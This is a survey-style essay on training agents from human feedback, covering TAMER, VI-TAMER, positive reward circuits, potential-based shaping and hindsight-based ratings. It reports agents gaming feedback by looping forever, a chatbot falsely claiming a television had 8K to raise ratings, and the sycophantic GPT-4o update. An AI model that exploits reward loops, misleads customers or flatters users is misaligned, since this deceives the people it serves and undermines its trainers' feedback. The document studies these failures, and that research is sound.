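Shah and colleagues proposed a variant, E-COACH, that multiplies each update by γ^*t*, where *t* is the number of steps since the start, and uses a record that never fades. They proved that E-COACH converges under all three types of feedback. If the feedback is immediate rewards, the record adds them up into an estimate of *Q*^π. If it is advantages, the later ones average to 0 while the agent follows its own policy, which leaves only the advantage of the action in question.

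The proof for labels is less reassuring because it assumes that an agent that always acts correctly collects a 1 at every step forever. It therefore doesn't cover tasks that end, such as the errand, where these labels keep a far-sighted agent shuttling. The proofs also assume a perfectly consistent trainer. In a small grid world with this kind of idealised feedback, E-COACH did well in all three cases, while TAMER did badly with immediate rewards because it relies on the trainer to have already taken later consequences into account.

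### Signals rather than payments

People seldom seem to give immediate rewards in this sense. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to distinguish feedback meant as reward from feedback meant to tell an agent which actions are correct. A teacher giving rewards has to make sure the agent can't gain by walking in circles, which isn't a concern for a teacher who is only telling it which actions are correct.

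Ho and colleagues asked people to teach virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden, on a grid of three by three tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 dogs taking one step each, which covered every possible move. The feedback from 36 of them contained at least one profitable loop, a route that returned to its starting tile with a positive total. One loop led along the path and back through the garden, and its six steps earned an average total of 1.20, on a scale from −1 to 1 per step. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people, half of whom could use only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half only scolding and praise. The results were almost the same, with profitable loops in the feedback from 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

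But people who used feedback as a signal didn't all signal the same thing. Fifteen of the 39 people roughly followed the expected pattern, rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and the remaining eight fell into smaller groups. When asked beforehand to describe the task, 11 of the 16 mentioned getting to the house, so most of them had understood it. From their feedback alone, the dog could learn where it was allowed to walk but not which way to go, whatever learning algorithm it used.

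In another experiment, 41 people played a game in which they trained a dog over a series of short rounds, called days. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, and it improved for four days and then performed perfectly for seven. Rewards for the correct steps along the path gradually fell but were still around 0.4 on the twelfth day. If the rewards were fixed labels, they would not have fallen, and if they were only comments on improvement, they should have reached 0, so people again seem to do something in between. Their ratings of the dog's current ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with the truth, compared with 0.49 for their ratings of its day-to-day improvement. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), researchers have paid little attention to whether users can tell if their feedback has made an agent better.

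Finally, Ho and colleagues ran three studies with 180 people each, in which the learner did respond to feedback. Some learners tried to maximise it, and others treated it as evidence about what the trainer wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to enter the house. People didn't reduce their rewards when a learner exploited them. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child rather than a dog. Simulated trainers using carefully chosen rewards could teach every type of learner, so the task itself was not the obstacle.

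People who receive the feedback seem to think the same way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people use feedback as an incentive by default, though it comes from one small grid with imaginary pupils. But a learner that treats feedback as a signal isn't always the easiest to teach, as Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*. Their task resembles the key errand. A dog starts next to its door, and the trainer has to teach it to go home from each of four tiles in a row. Because the dog must first visit the other tiles, the trainer has to reward it for walking away from the door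 and later reverse that lesson.

People succeeded in 47 to 51% of attempts to teach a myopic learner (γ = 0), depending on whether they could preview the effect of their feedback. With a far-sighted learner (γ = 0.9), they succeeded in only 22 to 25%. An ideal teacher could have taught every type of learner in 11 steps on average, so the difference lay in how well the learners suited people. Learners modelled on Ho and colleagues' signal readers also ignored future feedback, but only 26 to 33% of attempts to teach them succeeded. A likely reason is that they summed or averaged all past feedback for an action, while the myopic learner gave 90% of the weight to the latest. Old praise for leaving would then interfere once the trainer wanted the dog to come back.

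Chuang and colleagues also shuffled the order of the feedback each person had given for the same step. None of the simulated dogs trained on the shuffled feedback learned the task. People had been changing what they rewarded as the dog learned, and the timing of their feedback helped convey the task.

### Standards that move within minutes

A more recent paper, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), adds evidence from richer tasks that a trainer scores similar behaviour differently at different points in a single session. It reanalyses data from the earlier GUIDE project, in which 50 people gave continuous scores while watching agents learn three video games. They trained the agents for five minutes in a bowling game and for ten minutes each in a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek.

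The researchers cut the recordings into clips of three images and used an image-recognition network to find clips that looked alike. Similar clips often had very different scores, especially in the two longer games. One trainer, for example, gave clearly different feedback to near-identical clips at least 100 time steps apart. The researchers attribute this to trainers rewarding an agent for exploring at first but later expecting it to make progress.

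That is plausible, but the clips don't prove it. Three images don't show what happened earlier, and searching an empty corner may be sensible the first time and a waste of time the second, by exactly the same standard. Some of the variation may also be noise. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, found that people who scored the same robot data again were less consistent when they used a numerical scale than when they chose between good and bad. In that case the behaviour hadn't changed at all. (They still found numerical feedback useful if the learning program handled it properly.)

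Boredom may also contribute to a decline in feedback. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) recorded the faces of 72 people playing a video game with a robot, and found weaker expressions when the robot came over to help late in the session than when it helped earlier. These were facial reactions rather than deliberate scores, but they are a reason not to treat every decline in feedback as a judgement about progress.

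*Pref-GUIDE* deals with the problem by assuming that a trainer's standards stay constant for five seconds. It compares clips only within a window of that length and treats differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties. Agents did worse without the window, which is consistent with drift but doesn't rule out the alternatives. However, the method discards useful information if a trainer's scores changed because the agent's whole approach had improved since the first minute. A good animal trainer, for example, would reward exploration early and punish it later.

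The 2017 finding is still the usual view. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review cites MacGlashan and colleagues for the claim that human feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour and is better represented as an advantage than as a reward. The newer evidence makes it harder to treat a single number as an exact advantage, since the baseline may be moving for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### Whose foresight the feedback carries

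For a long-horizon goal, somebody has to work out what an action leads to, and who does this depends on which of the three meanings the feedback has. The example is again an agent that always goes right, with or without the key, and each attempt at the errand lasts at most 20 steps. The table shows the feedback an accurate trainer would give for each possible first step.

| Meaning of the feedback | First step left | First step right | Who looks ahead |
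|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | −1 | The agent |
| Label | Correct | Incorrect | The trainer, who works out the best route |
| Comment on improvement (*A*^π) | 0 | 0 | The trainer, who predicts what this agent will do next |

With rewards, the trainer can leave the planning to a far-sighted agent. The trainer needs to recognise success but does not need to know how to achieve it.

With labels, all the foresight is the trainer's, and so are any mistakes in it.

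The zeros for a comment on improvement are more surprising. Going left from cell 2 is the correct first step, but it is not yet an improvement, because this agent would then turn round, miss the key, and still end up with −20. Going left from cell 1 is an improvement, because the agent would pick up the key and its habit of going right would then take it to the door. The exact advantage of going left in cell 2 becomes positive only once the agent has some chance of going left again in cell 1. A trainer who gave such feedback would have to teach the route backwards from the key, and would first need the agent to wander into cell 1.

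A person who knew about the key would probably reward the first step left anyway, thinking of where it could lead rather than what this particular agent would do next. That helps the agent, but the person is then labelling the best route instead of commenting on the agent's actual prospects. The mixture of labels and comments that people seem to give therefore mainly conveys their own foresight. Commenting is easier in one respect, because people can recognise progress without knowing the best route. But they still have to recognise progress towards the final result, not just towards the door.

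## What happens when an agent plans ahead on the reward people give?

A far-sighted agent will do what the trainer wants only if the trainer's key presses add up to more reward for that behaviour than for anything else the agent could do. People who use their key presses as signals have no reason to keep track of that total, so an agent that maximises it may do something nobody wanted.

### Positive circuits

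Suppose the trainer in the key errand gives +1 for each step towards the door and 0 for each step away. Pushing against the locked door also gets 0, because it isn't a step. The agent receives no other reward. It is far-sighted (γ = 0.99) and has an accurate model of the corridor, including what the key does.

From the start in cell 2, fetching the key and opening the door brings 0 twice and then +1 four times, which is worth 3.9 after discounting. The agent can also go straight to the locked door and pace between cells 3 and 4. From cell 3, pacing brings +1 on every other step:

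1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50

So the agent paces forever, although it can open the door. Knox and Stone call a loop like this, which yields net positive reward, a positive circuit.

A reward for opening the door would solve this only if it exceeded what the agent could earn by pacing. An agent in cell 3 with the key can still earn about 50 by pacing, so the trainer would have to press the reward key about 50 times as the door opened. At γ = 1, the total reward from pacing has no upper limit, so no finite reward for opening the door could exceed it.

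If steps away from the door get −1 instead of 0, each round of pacing adds up to 0 at γ = 1, so the agent can't keep accumulating reward by pacing. But it still has no reason to do the errand. At γ = 0.99, going to the locked door and staying there is worth 1.99, while fetching the key and opening the door is worth 1.87, because the punishments come first. At γ = 1 both are worth 2, so the agent has no preference between them.

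### Extra reward that leaves the goal alone

The best-known positive circuit involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught an agent to balance and then to ride to a goal. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that the agent got extra reward for progress towards the goal, and learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward forever. The loop can yield net reward only if the agent gains more by riding towards the goal than it loses by riding away.

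Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and every step right or down earned a bonus. The agent's performance got worse with practice, as it learned to collect the bonus indefinitely without finishing.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to give extra reward safely. The designer attaches a score Φ(*s*), known as a potential, to every state. A step from *s* to *s*′ then earns a bonus on top of the task's own reward:

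*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Their theorem is that this bonus never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a whole run:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(*s*₁) from the second, and so on through the sum, leaving only −Φ(*s*₀). This depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their order stays the same. (In a task that ends, the final state needs a potential of 0. Otherwise a term is left over that can depend on how and when the agent finishes.) The performance difference lemma relies on the same cancellation.

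At γ = 1, potentials work like heights on a map. A walker who returns to the starting point has gone down as much as up, and in the same way an agent that completes a loop gains no net reward. In the errand, each cell's number is its potential, and the +1 and −1 are the changes in potential from one cell to the next. The feedback on any route from cell 2 to cell 4 therefore adds up to 2.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, summarised by Harutyunyan and colleagues, that potential-based shaping is the only form of bonus guaranteed to be safe when the designer doesn't know how the environment works. In a particular environment, other changes may be harmless too, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies. Research on potential-based shaping continues, for instance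 in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025).

However, the theorem guarantees that the bonus won't interfere with the task's own reward, which is little help when the trainer's feedback is the agent's only reward. Potential-based feedback alone gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another, which is why opening the door and standing in front of it had the same value at γ = 1. To convey a goal, the trainer has to give feedback that isn't potential-based, which can create a positive circuit.

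### How often people's feedback contains a loop

People tend to reward more than they punish, which is one reason to expect positive circuits in their feedback. In a 2008 study by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 69.8% of the feedback was positive. According to Knox and Stone, 16 of the 18 participants gave more rewards than punishments even in the first quarter of the session, when the agents generally performed worst.

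Knox and Stone found the same tendency in two earlier TAMER studies, one with 27 people training Tetris agents and one with 19 people training Mountain Car agents. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game and in many cases averaged less than one.

But feedback can contain a positive circuit even when it isn't positive overall. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, people judged every possible move of the virtual dogs exactly once, so repeated moves didn't get extra weight. The average rating was almost balanced, at −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet when the researchers calculated the policy that would collect the most reward from each person's ratings at γ = 0.99, it went in a loop for 38 of the 39 people. A loop yields a net reward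 whenever the punishments on the way back are too small to cancel the rewards on the way out, and a trainer can easily create one while punishing a great deal elsewhere.

The scale may have created these loops, since it treats an electric shock and a biscuit as equal and opposite, so Ho and colleagues also asked people what a dog would prefer. Of the 39 people, 25 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by two praises than nothing. The researchers used these answers to decide whether a loop through the garden gave a net reward. The count of 36 people out of 39 given earlier comes from this stricter method.

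Trainers may eventually stop giving a loop a positive total reward if the training goes well. In the experiments where the dog improved over several days regardless of feedback, Ho and colleagues had it walk a six-step loop at the end. People who had seen two days of perfect behaviour gave this loop an average total reward of 0.67. A different group, who had seen seven perfect days, gave it 0.19, which was not significantly different from 0. However, the researchers tested only this one loop, and the dog had already learned the task. A far-sighted agent could find a loop with a positive total reward long before it had behaved perfectly for a week.

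### VI-TAMER, an agent that plans on predicted feedback

Knox and Stone wanted to find out which discount factor γ works best with the feedback people actually give. Testing this requires an agent that is good at maximising feedback, because otherwise a failure might just mean that the agent planned badly.

Their program, VI-TAMER, combines TAMER with a standard planning method called value iteration. While TAMER fits its model *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) of the trainer's feedback, the planner keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the most predicted feedback that the agent could collect from each state onwards. It starts with 0 for every state and repeatedly applies the update

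*V*(*s*) ← max [*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s*′)], taken over the actions *a*

where *s*′ is the state that action *a* leads to. The first sweep through the states takes account of the next step, and later sweeps extend this further into the future. With feedback of +1 and 0 in the errand, for instance, the value of cell 3 without the key is 1 after the first sweep and climbs towards 50 as the planner takes more rounds of pacing into account. The agent then chooses

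*a* = argmax [*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s*′)]

At γ = 0, the second term disappears and the agent acts like an ordinary TAMER agent. At higher values of γ, it may take a step with poor predicted feedback because that step leads to better predicted feedback later.

VI-TAMER is given the outcome of each move in advance, so the trainer has to teach it only what is worth doing. In these experiments, it updated its model after every step and, unlike the 2009 version of TAMER, counted a step without feedback as 0, so the trainer's silence also affected what it learned.

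In the test task, a robot frog called Kermitbot had to find water in a 30-cell maze. The shortest route took 19 moves, and the robot moved about every 0.8 seconds. The planner swept through every cell once every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times per move, so its plan usually reflected new feedback within a few moves.

Knox and Stone recruited the trainers on Mechanical Turk. Each person first steered the robot to the water three times with the arrow keys and then practised training it. The instructions didn't suggest any strategy for giving feedback.

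### When reaching the goal ends the task

Knox and Stone also analysed feedback from the 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents in 2009. Using a model of each person's feedback, they trained a new learner to maximise the predicted feedback at various discount factors. The learner had 4,000 attempts with each model and at most 400 steps per attempt.

At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car used up its 400 steps without reaching the top of the hill. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. At γ = 1, the agent often drove well for a while before its performance collapsed. With every model, it collected more predicted feedback per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it was learning from the feedback. The researchers watched the agents for five of the models, and each kept repeating roughly the same circuit.

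These trainers had been teaching myopic agents, though, and might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one. In the maze experiment, people therefore trained VI-TAMER agents that already used the discount factor under test. The 42 trainers were divided into groups of seven to ten, one for each value of γ (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1). Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves, which took about four minutes.

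Agents with a higher γ did worse. The share that reached the water all five times was significantly lower at γ = 0.9 (*p* = 0.03) and γ = 1 (*p* = 0.0006) than at γ = 0. The difference between γ = 0.7 and γ = 0 wasn't significant.

The trainers tried to adapt. All the trainers of myopic agents gave mostly reward, while most trainers of agents with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave mostly punishment. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. In every group, the agents that never reached the water had received more reward relative to punishment than any agent that did. This is what one would expect if the agents were looping to collect the extra reward, but it would be very strange if feedback worked as the incentive the trainers presumably hoped it would be.

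Knox and Stone searched the 42 reward models directly for loops and found at least one positive circuit in 35 of them. An agent planning on any of those 35 at γ = 1 would have no reason to go to the water. Even among trainers who mostly punished, half created a positive circuit. In the seven models without one, the trainer had given less than 0.63 units of reward for every unit of punishment.

One remedy is to make all feedback negative, so that the agent loses the fewest points by finishing as soon as possible. This works if every ending is good. But if the task is to drive somewhere without crashing, a crash also ends the trip and may be the quickest way to stop losing points. The trainer also could no longer tell the agent which endings are good.

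Shifting the feedback so that the highest value in every state is 0, as Knox and colleagues later did with estimates of *A*\*, would also remove the loops. But the trainer would then again have to specify the right action in every state.

After these experiments, the evidence favoured myopic learning for tasks that end at a goal. Knox and Stone suggested in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that if γ = 0 proved best in general, researchers might need another name for human feedback to avoid confusing it with reward in the usual sense.

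### When reaching the goal starts the next round

The robot avoided the water, its goal, because it would receive no more reward after reaching it. Knox and Stone therefore had the robot reappear at the start when it reached the water, and the agent treated feedback in the new round as a consequence of finishing the old one. They call this version of the task continuing, as opposed to episodic. The result first appeared in their paper *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*.

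To see why this might help, suppose a trainer's generosity adds the same amount *c* to the feedback at every step. In a task that never ends, this adds

*c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − γ)

to the return of every policy, so it doesn't affect which is best. In a task that ends after *T* steps, it adds only *c*(1 − γ^*T*)/(1 − γ). This is larger when *T* is larger, so a generous trainer is in effect paying the agent to take its time.

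The change greatly affects the agent's behaviour in the errand. Suppose opening the door puts the agent back in cell 2 without the key, and the trainer still gives +1 for steps towards the door and 0 for steps away. Pacing earns one point every two steps, but the errand earns more, at four points every six steps. The agent therefore keeps fetching the key and opening the door, although the trainer's feedback hasn't changed. The table gives the values from cell 2 at γ = 0.99.

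| Feedback for a step towards / away from the door | After the door opens | Going to the locked door and pacing or waiting there | Doing the errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / 0 | The task ends | 50.7 | 3.9 |
| +1 / 0 | The agent starts again | 50.7 | 66.0 |
| +1 / −1 | The task ends | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| +1 / −1 | The agent starts again | 2.0 | 32.0 |

This success is partly luck, because the trainer is actually rewarding movement to the right, and each restart in cell 2 gives the agent two more cells to cross. If the agent restarted in cell 4 instead, it would have to take four unrewarded steps to earn four rewarded ones, and at γ = 0.99 finishing would be worth slightly less than pacing (49.0 against 49.7). So a continuing task removes the penalty for finishing, but it doesn't guarantee that the feedback favours finishing.

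Planning ahead on human reward worked well in the maze. The experiment had 107 trainers after exclusions, in groups of 20 to 23. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times within 300 moves, the highest success rate of any group. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time people had successfully trained a far-sighted agent through live feedback. The groups with γ below 1 didn't differ significantly from each other, so far-sighted agents were about as easy to train as myopic ones. Only 12 of 23 agents succeeded at γ = 1. That setting is a poor choice for a task without an end because the total feedback may be infinite.

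A high ratio of reward to punishment was also no longer a handicap. When γ was 0.9 or below, agents with a higher ratio tended to be more successful.

### A goal or only a route?

There is little reason to use far-sighted agents unless they do better than myopic ones. They should do better when something changes, as when the key moves to cell 3 in the earlier example. Knox and Stone tested this with the agents that had already reached the water five times, so all of them had learned a way to get there.

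In one test, the researchers started each agent from ten different cells off the best route, which it might never have visited during training. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents reached the water from all ten within 100 moves. Agents with lower discount factors did so less often.

The other test blocked the best route with an obstacle two cells before the water. The researchers set the predicted feedback for moving into the blocked cell to 0, since the agent couldn't know how the trainer would judge that move. At γ = 0.99, 9 of the 19 agents reached the water within 100 moves, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1. No agent with γ below 0.9 did.

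This is evidence that step-level feedback can sometimes convey more than a route. A myopic agent has learned which move to prefer in each cell. If that move is impossible, the agent takes the remaining move with the highest predicted feedback, which may not lead to the goal. A far-sighted agent has also learned which parts of the maze are worth reaching, and it can use its map to find other ways there. The trainers hadn't taught the detour, so the agents that found it must have worked it out from feedback about other moves.

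Knox and Stone caution that agents with different discount factors may not have entered the unfamiliar cells equally often during training. If the far-sighted agents had been there more often, their trainers would have had more chances to give feedback about those cells.

It is also unclear how much the trainers' feedback conveyed about the water. Some trainers described rewarding each move that followed the right route and punishing the rest. As Knox and Stone note, feedback like this contains no information about the goal. But it could still make a detour to the water worthwhile, because in the continuing version reaching the water returns the agent to the start of the route, where it can earn the same rewards again. The agent would then be going to the water to collect more reward elsewhere, much like the agent in the errand that opened the door to get back to cell 2. For a trainer who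 only wants the agent to reach the water, this makes no practical difference until the agent finds another way back to the start.

Ten of the 19 agents failed the test with the obstacle, even though they had the same map, discount factor and planner as the nine that passed. Presumably the difference was in the feedback. The trainers could not have noticed it, because all 19 agents had learned to reach the water during training.

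Knox and Stone raise the possibility that an agent could learn a policy far better than any its trainer had in mind. Their tests don't show this, because the trainers had already steered the robot to the water, and the agents were only recovering from a change to a task that a person could solve at a glance.

### When the planning is less thorough

VI-TAMER could plan so well because the maze was tiny. With 30 cells, four moves in each and 40 sweeps, the planner made about 4,800 updates between moves. The number of states grows very fast as a task gets more complicated. For example, a room with 30 on/off switches has over a billion states, and no planner could sweep through them all 40 times in 0.8 seconds on an ordinary computer.

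Planners for larger tasks therefore usually focus on situations the agent could reach soon. To see how this affects learning from people, Knox and Stone built a variant, aVI-TAMER, that simulates sequences of 40 moves from the robot's current cell and updates its value estimates only for the moves in those sequences. It chooses the sequences with a tree-search method that had been successful in the board game Go.

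aVI-TAMER did much worse than VI-TAMER, even in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99. VI-TAMER agents took a median of 70 moves to reach the water for the first time, and aVI-TAMER agents took 250. The difference in how many agents went on to reach it ten times was also highly significant.

Knox and Stone think this is another effect of people's generosity. All values start at 0, and mostly positive feedback raises the values of the cells around the robot. Distant cells stay at 0 because the planner hasn't updated them, so the robot stays where the values are higher. The planner then spends even more of its updates on the same area. Feedback on the moves next to the water would lead the robot there, but the trainer can't give it because the robot never makes those moves.

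The variant also made fewer updates per move, with a median of 589 in this condition, but the researchers doubt that this was the main problem. Four times as many updates would have extended the exhaustive part of its search by less than one move. Starting with higher values might be a more promising remedy, since it would make unexplored cells look attractive. But if those values are too high, the agent will explore for a long time regardless of what the trainer does, and the trainer may conclude that it isn't learning.

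With the weaker planner, whether the task was episodic or continuing no longer made a clear difference. A continuing version of Mountain Car, using the feedback from 2009 and another learner that concentrated on nearby states, gave a slightly better result. Performance improved at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by up to 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99. But performance was still especially poor above γ = 0.9, and even at the best setting, γ = 0.7, the agent didn't do significantly better than a myopic one.

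Knox and Stone's last experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water was. A robot that fell in went back to the start. In the episodic version, falling in ended the attempt just as reaching the water did, so an agent that received only punishment would do best to jump into the pit. VI-TAMER in the continuing version again performed best overall.

In the episodic version, however, significantly more agents reached the water ten times with the weaker planner than with VI-TAMER (*p* = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits in its trainer's feedback. The result comes from one comparison between groups of 14 and 16 people, and the researchers hadn't predicted it, but it fits the Mountain Car results, where agents got worse at the task as they got better at collecting feedback. If the feedback favours the wrong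 behaviour, a more capable planner may find that behaviour sooner.

The later work by Ho and colleagues supports the claim that people's feedback contains many loops an agent can repeat for a net gain in reward, but their grid was even smaller than the maze. Neither set of experiments shows that far-sighted learning from live feedback would work in a task too large to plan exhaustively. Knox and Stone recommended far-sighted learning only for research and advised using myopic agents in applications for the time being, which leaves the trainer to plan ahead.

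## Can a trainer judge a step whose consequences come much later?

With a myopic agent, each key press reflects the trainer's prediction of what the step will lead to, and that prediction can be wrong even when nothing in the task is hidden.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a formal account of the difference between judging early and judging late. Let *U* be the total discounted reward that a person gets from what happens after an interaction with an AI system. Then

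foresight value = E[*U*], given what the person believes when the interaction ends

hindsight value = E[*U*], given the real state of the world, or a simulation of it

Immediate feedback depends on the foresight value, which is the person's prediction of a step's later consequences. That prediction can be wrong because the person failed to foresee something or because the AI system gave them a false impression.

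### Steps that only make other steps possible

A trainer who adds up the errand's own rewards but can look only five steps ahead would score going left, going right and waiting equally as first steps, at −5 each, because the door can't open before the sixth step. Looking six steps ahead, the trainer would score going left at 4 and the other two at −6. The first step left only makes later steps possible, and a trainer who also likes to see the agent near the door would rate it below waiting.

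*Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) proves that a judge who looks a fixed number of steps ahead can undervalue a step whose benefit comes later, however large that number is. The paper studies programs that choose scientific experiments rather than people who train agents, but the difficulty is similar. Building a microscope reveals nothing about a cell, though it makes later observations possible. Suppose a program scores each action by the information it will yield within *d* steps, and the microscope takes more than *d* steps to build. The first step of building it then gets the same score as an expense that achieves nothing, and any test that yields even a little information scores higher.

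This can waste a lot of resources. Suppose a test uses 1 unit of resources and answers a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 5,600 tests on average. If three building steps at 10 units each would make an exact test possible, the answer would take only 31 units, but a program that looks two steps ahead never starts building. A program that looks further ahead would build the exact test, but it would fail in the same way if building required enough additional steps.

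Hassoon and Dredze don't claim that such long chains are common in real science. People can also know from experience that microscopes are useful without working out every observation in advance, which these programs can't do. A trainer is therefore most likely to punish a preparatory step when they don't recognise it as preparation.

### Marking progress and setbacks

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried moment-by-moment judgement on a large scale in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their agents, which had already learned to imitate people, acted in a simulated house, where a person asked them questions or gave them instructions, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. Raters then watched recordings and marked the moments when an agent made progress towards its goal or moved away from it. For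 example, picking up the right object counted as progress, and dropping it on the floor counted as a setback. Raters made about 14 marks per five-minute episode, and 5.1 million in total.

From these marks, a program learned a score *U*(*t*) for everything that had happened up to time *t*. If a rater had marked progress between two moments, the later one should score higher, and after a setback it should score lower. The modelled probability that a rater prefers the later moment *t*′ to *t* is

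1/(1 + e^−(*U*(*t*′) − *U*(*t*)))

The agent's reward for each step was the change in this score, *U*(*t* + 1) − *U*(*t*). As with potentials, the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up without discounting, leaving the final score minus the first. An agent therefore can't gain reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same object, unless the model gives a higher score to a history with more repetitions.

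On a test of putting one object next to another, agents trained on the marks succeeded about twice as often as agents that had only imitated people. In live sessions, people judged 89% of interactions successful, about 93% of the success rate of humans in the same role. After two rounds of feedback on building towers, the agent outperformed people at that task.

But these tasks were short. People gave an average of 3.5 instructions per five-minute session, or about one every minute and a half. The raters also worked from recordings, so they could check what happened next before marking a moment, which a trainer pressing keys live can't do.

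Abramson and colleagues warned that their approach might produce myopic agents. Raters may concentrate on changes that are easy to judge at the time, and the method treats every mark as equally important. The agent may then avoid an action that raters have often marked as a setback, even when the goal requires it. For example, an agent asked to put a red block at the bottom of a finished tower must first take the tower apart. If raters usually mark the loss of a block as a setback, each block the agent removes will lower its reward. A far-sighted agent could still take the tower apart if the rebuilt tower scored highly enough, but that requires the raters' marks to sum to the right total over the whole job.

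This was a caution rather than a finding, since the team didn't test the method on long tasks. As a remedy, they suggested collecting judgements of longer interactions, though this would mean having fewer judgements.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues measured how much people's ratings change once they know the outcome. Their main setting was an online shop where a chatbot knew the details of three products and the customer didn't. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television.

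The researchers trained two versions of the chatbot, one on judgements made right after the conversation and the other on judgements made after the judge had also seen whether the purchase met the requirement. During training, a language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and acted as the judge.

They then recruited 200 people and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used each version. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

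| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

(True utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with less for paying more than necessary.)

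The chatbot trained on immediate judgements was much worse than the one trained on hindsight, but customers' first ratings did not show this. Customers who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings tended to get higher true utility, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. Training on immediate judgements had rewarded that chatbot for raising expectations, and in one example it assured a customer that a television of unspecified resolution had 8K. The reliability of people's forecasts can therefore depend on whether the agent has learned to influence them.

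The simulations support the same conclusion. One chatbot trained on immediate judgements reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. When it was trained on judgements made with hindsight, its rating was 0.41 but its true utility was 0.18. Immediate judgements did less damage (a true utility of −0.51) when the chatbot learned from a fixed set of them instead of continually producing new replies to maximise a learned reward.

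Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes because letting people suffer real ones would be slow and sometimes unethical. They argue that the simulation can help even if it is inaccurate. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer buys but not on what the chatbot claimed about it, so the chatbot gains nothing by overselling. True utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the chatbot's own smaller model simulated the outcomes. However, the simulation only removes the incentive to mislead. If it wrongly predicts that a bad product will please customers, the chatbot will still learn to recommend that product.

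The outcomes were also about as simple as possible, since they depended only on whether a product had a certain feature. That is closer to revealing a hidden fact than to following a chain of consequences over months. Liang and colleagues say that processes with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

### The thumbs-up in ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are step-level feedback on a conversation, since a user can rate a reply before finding out whether its advice was good.

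Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small number of users in its trials seemed to like it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

It is unclear how much of this the ratings caused. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. It published no measurements of how users fared afterwards. The episode is good evidence that users can favour behaviour that the developer rejects within days, but weaker evidence about lasting harm.

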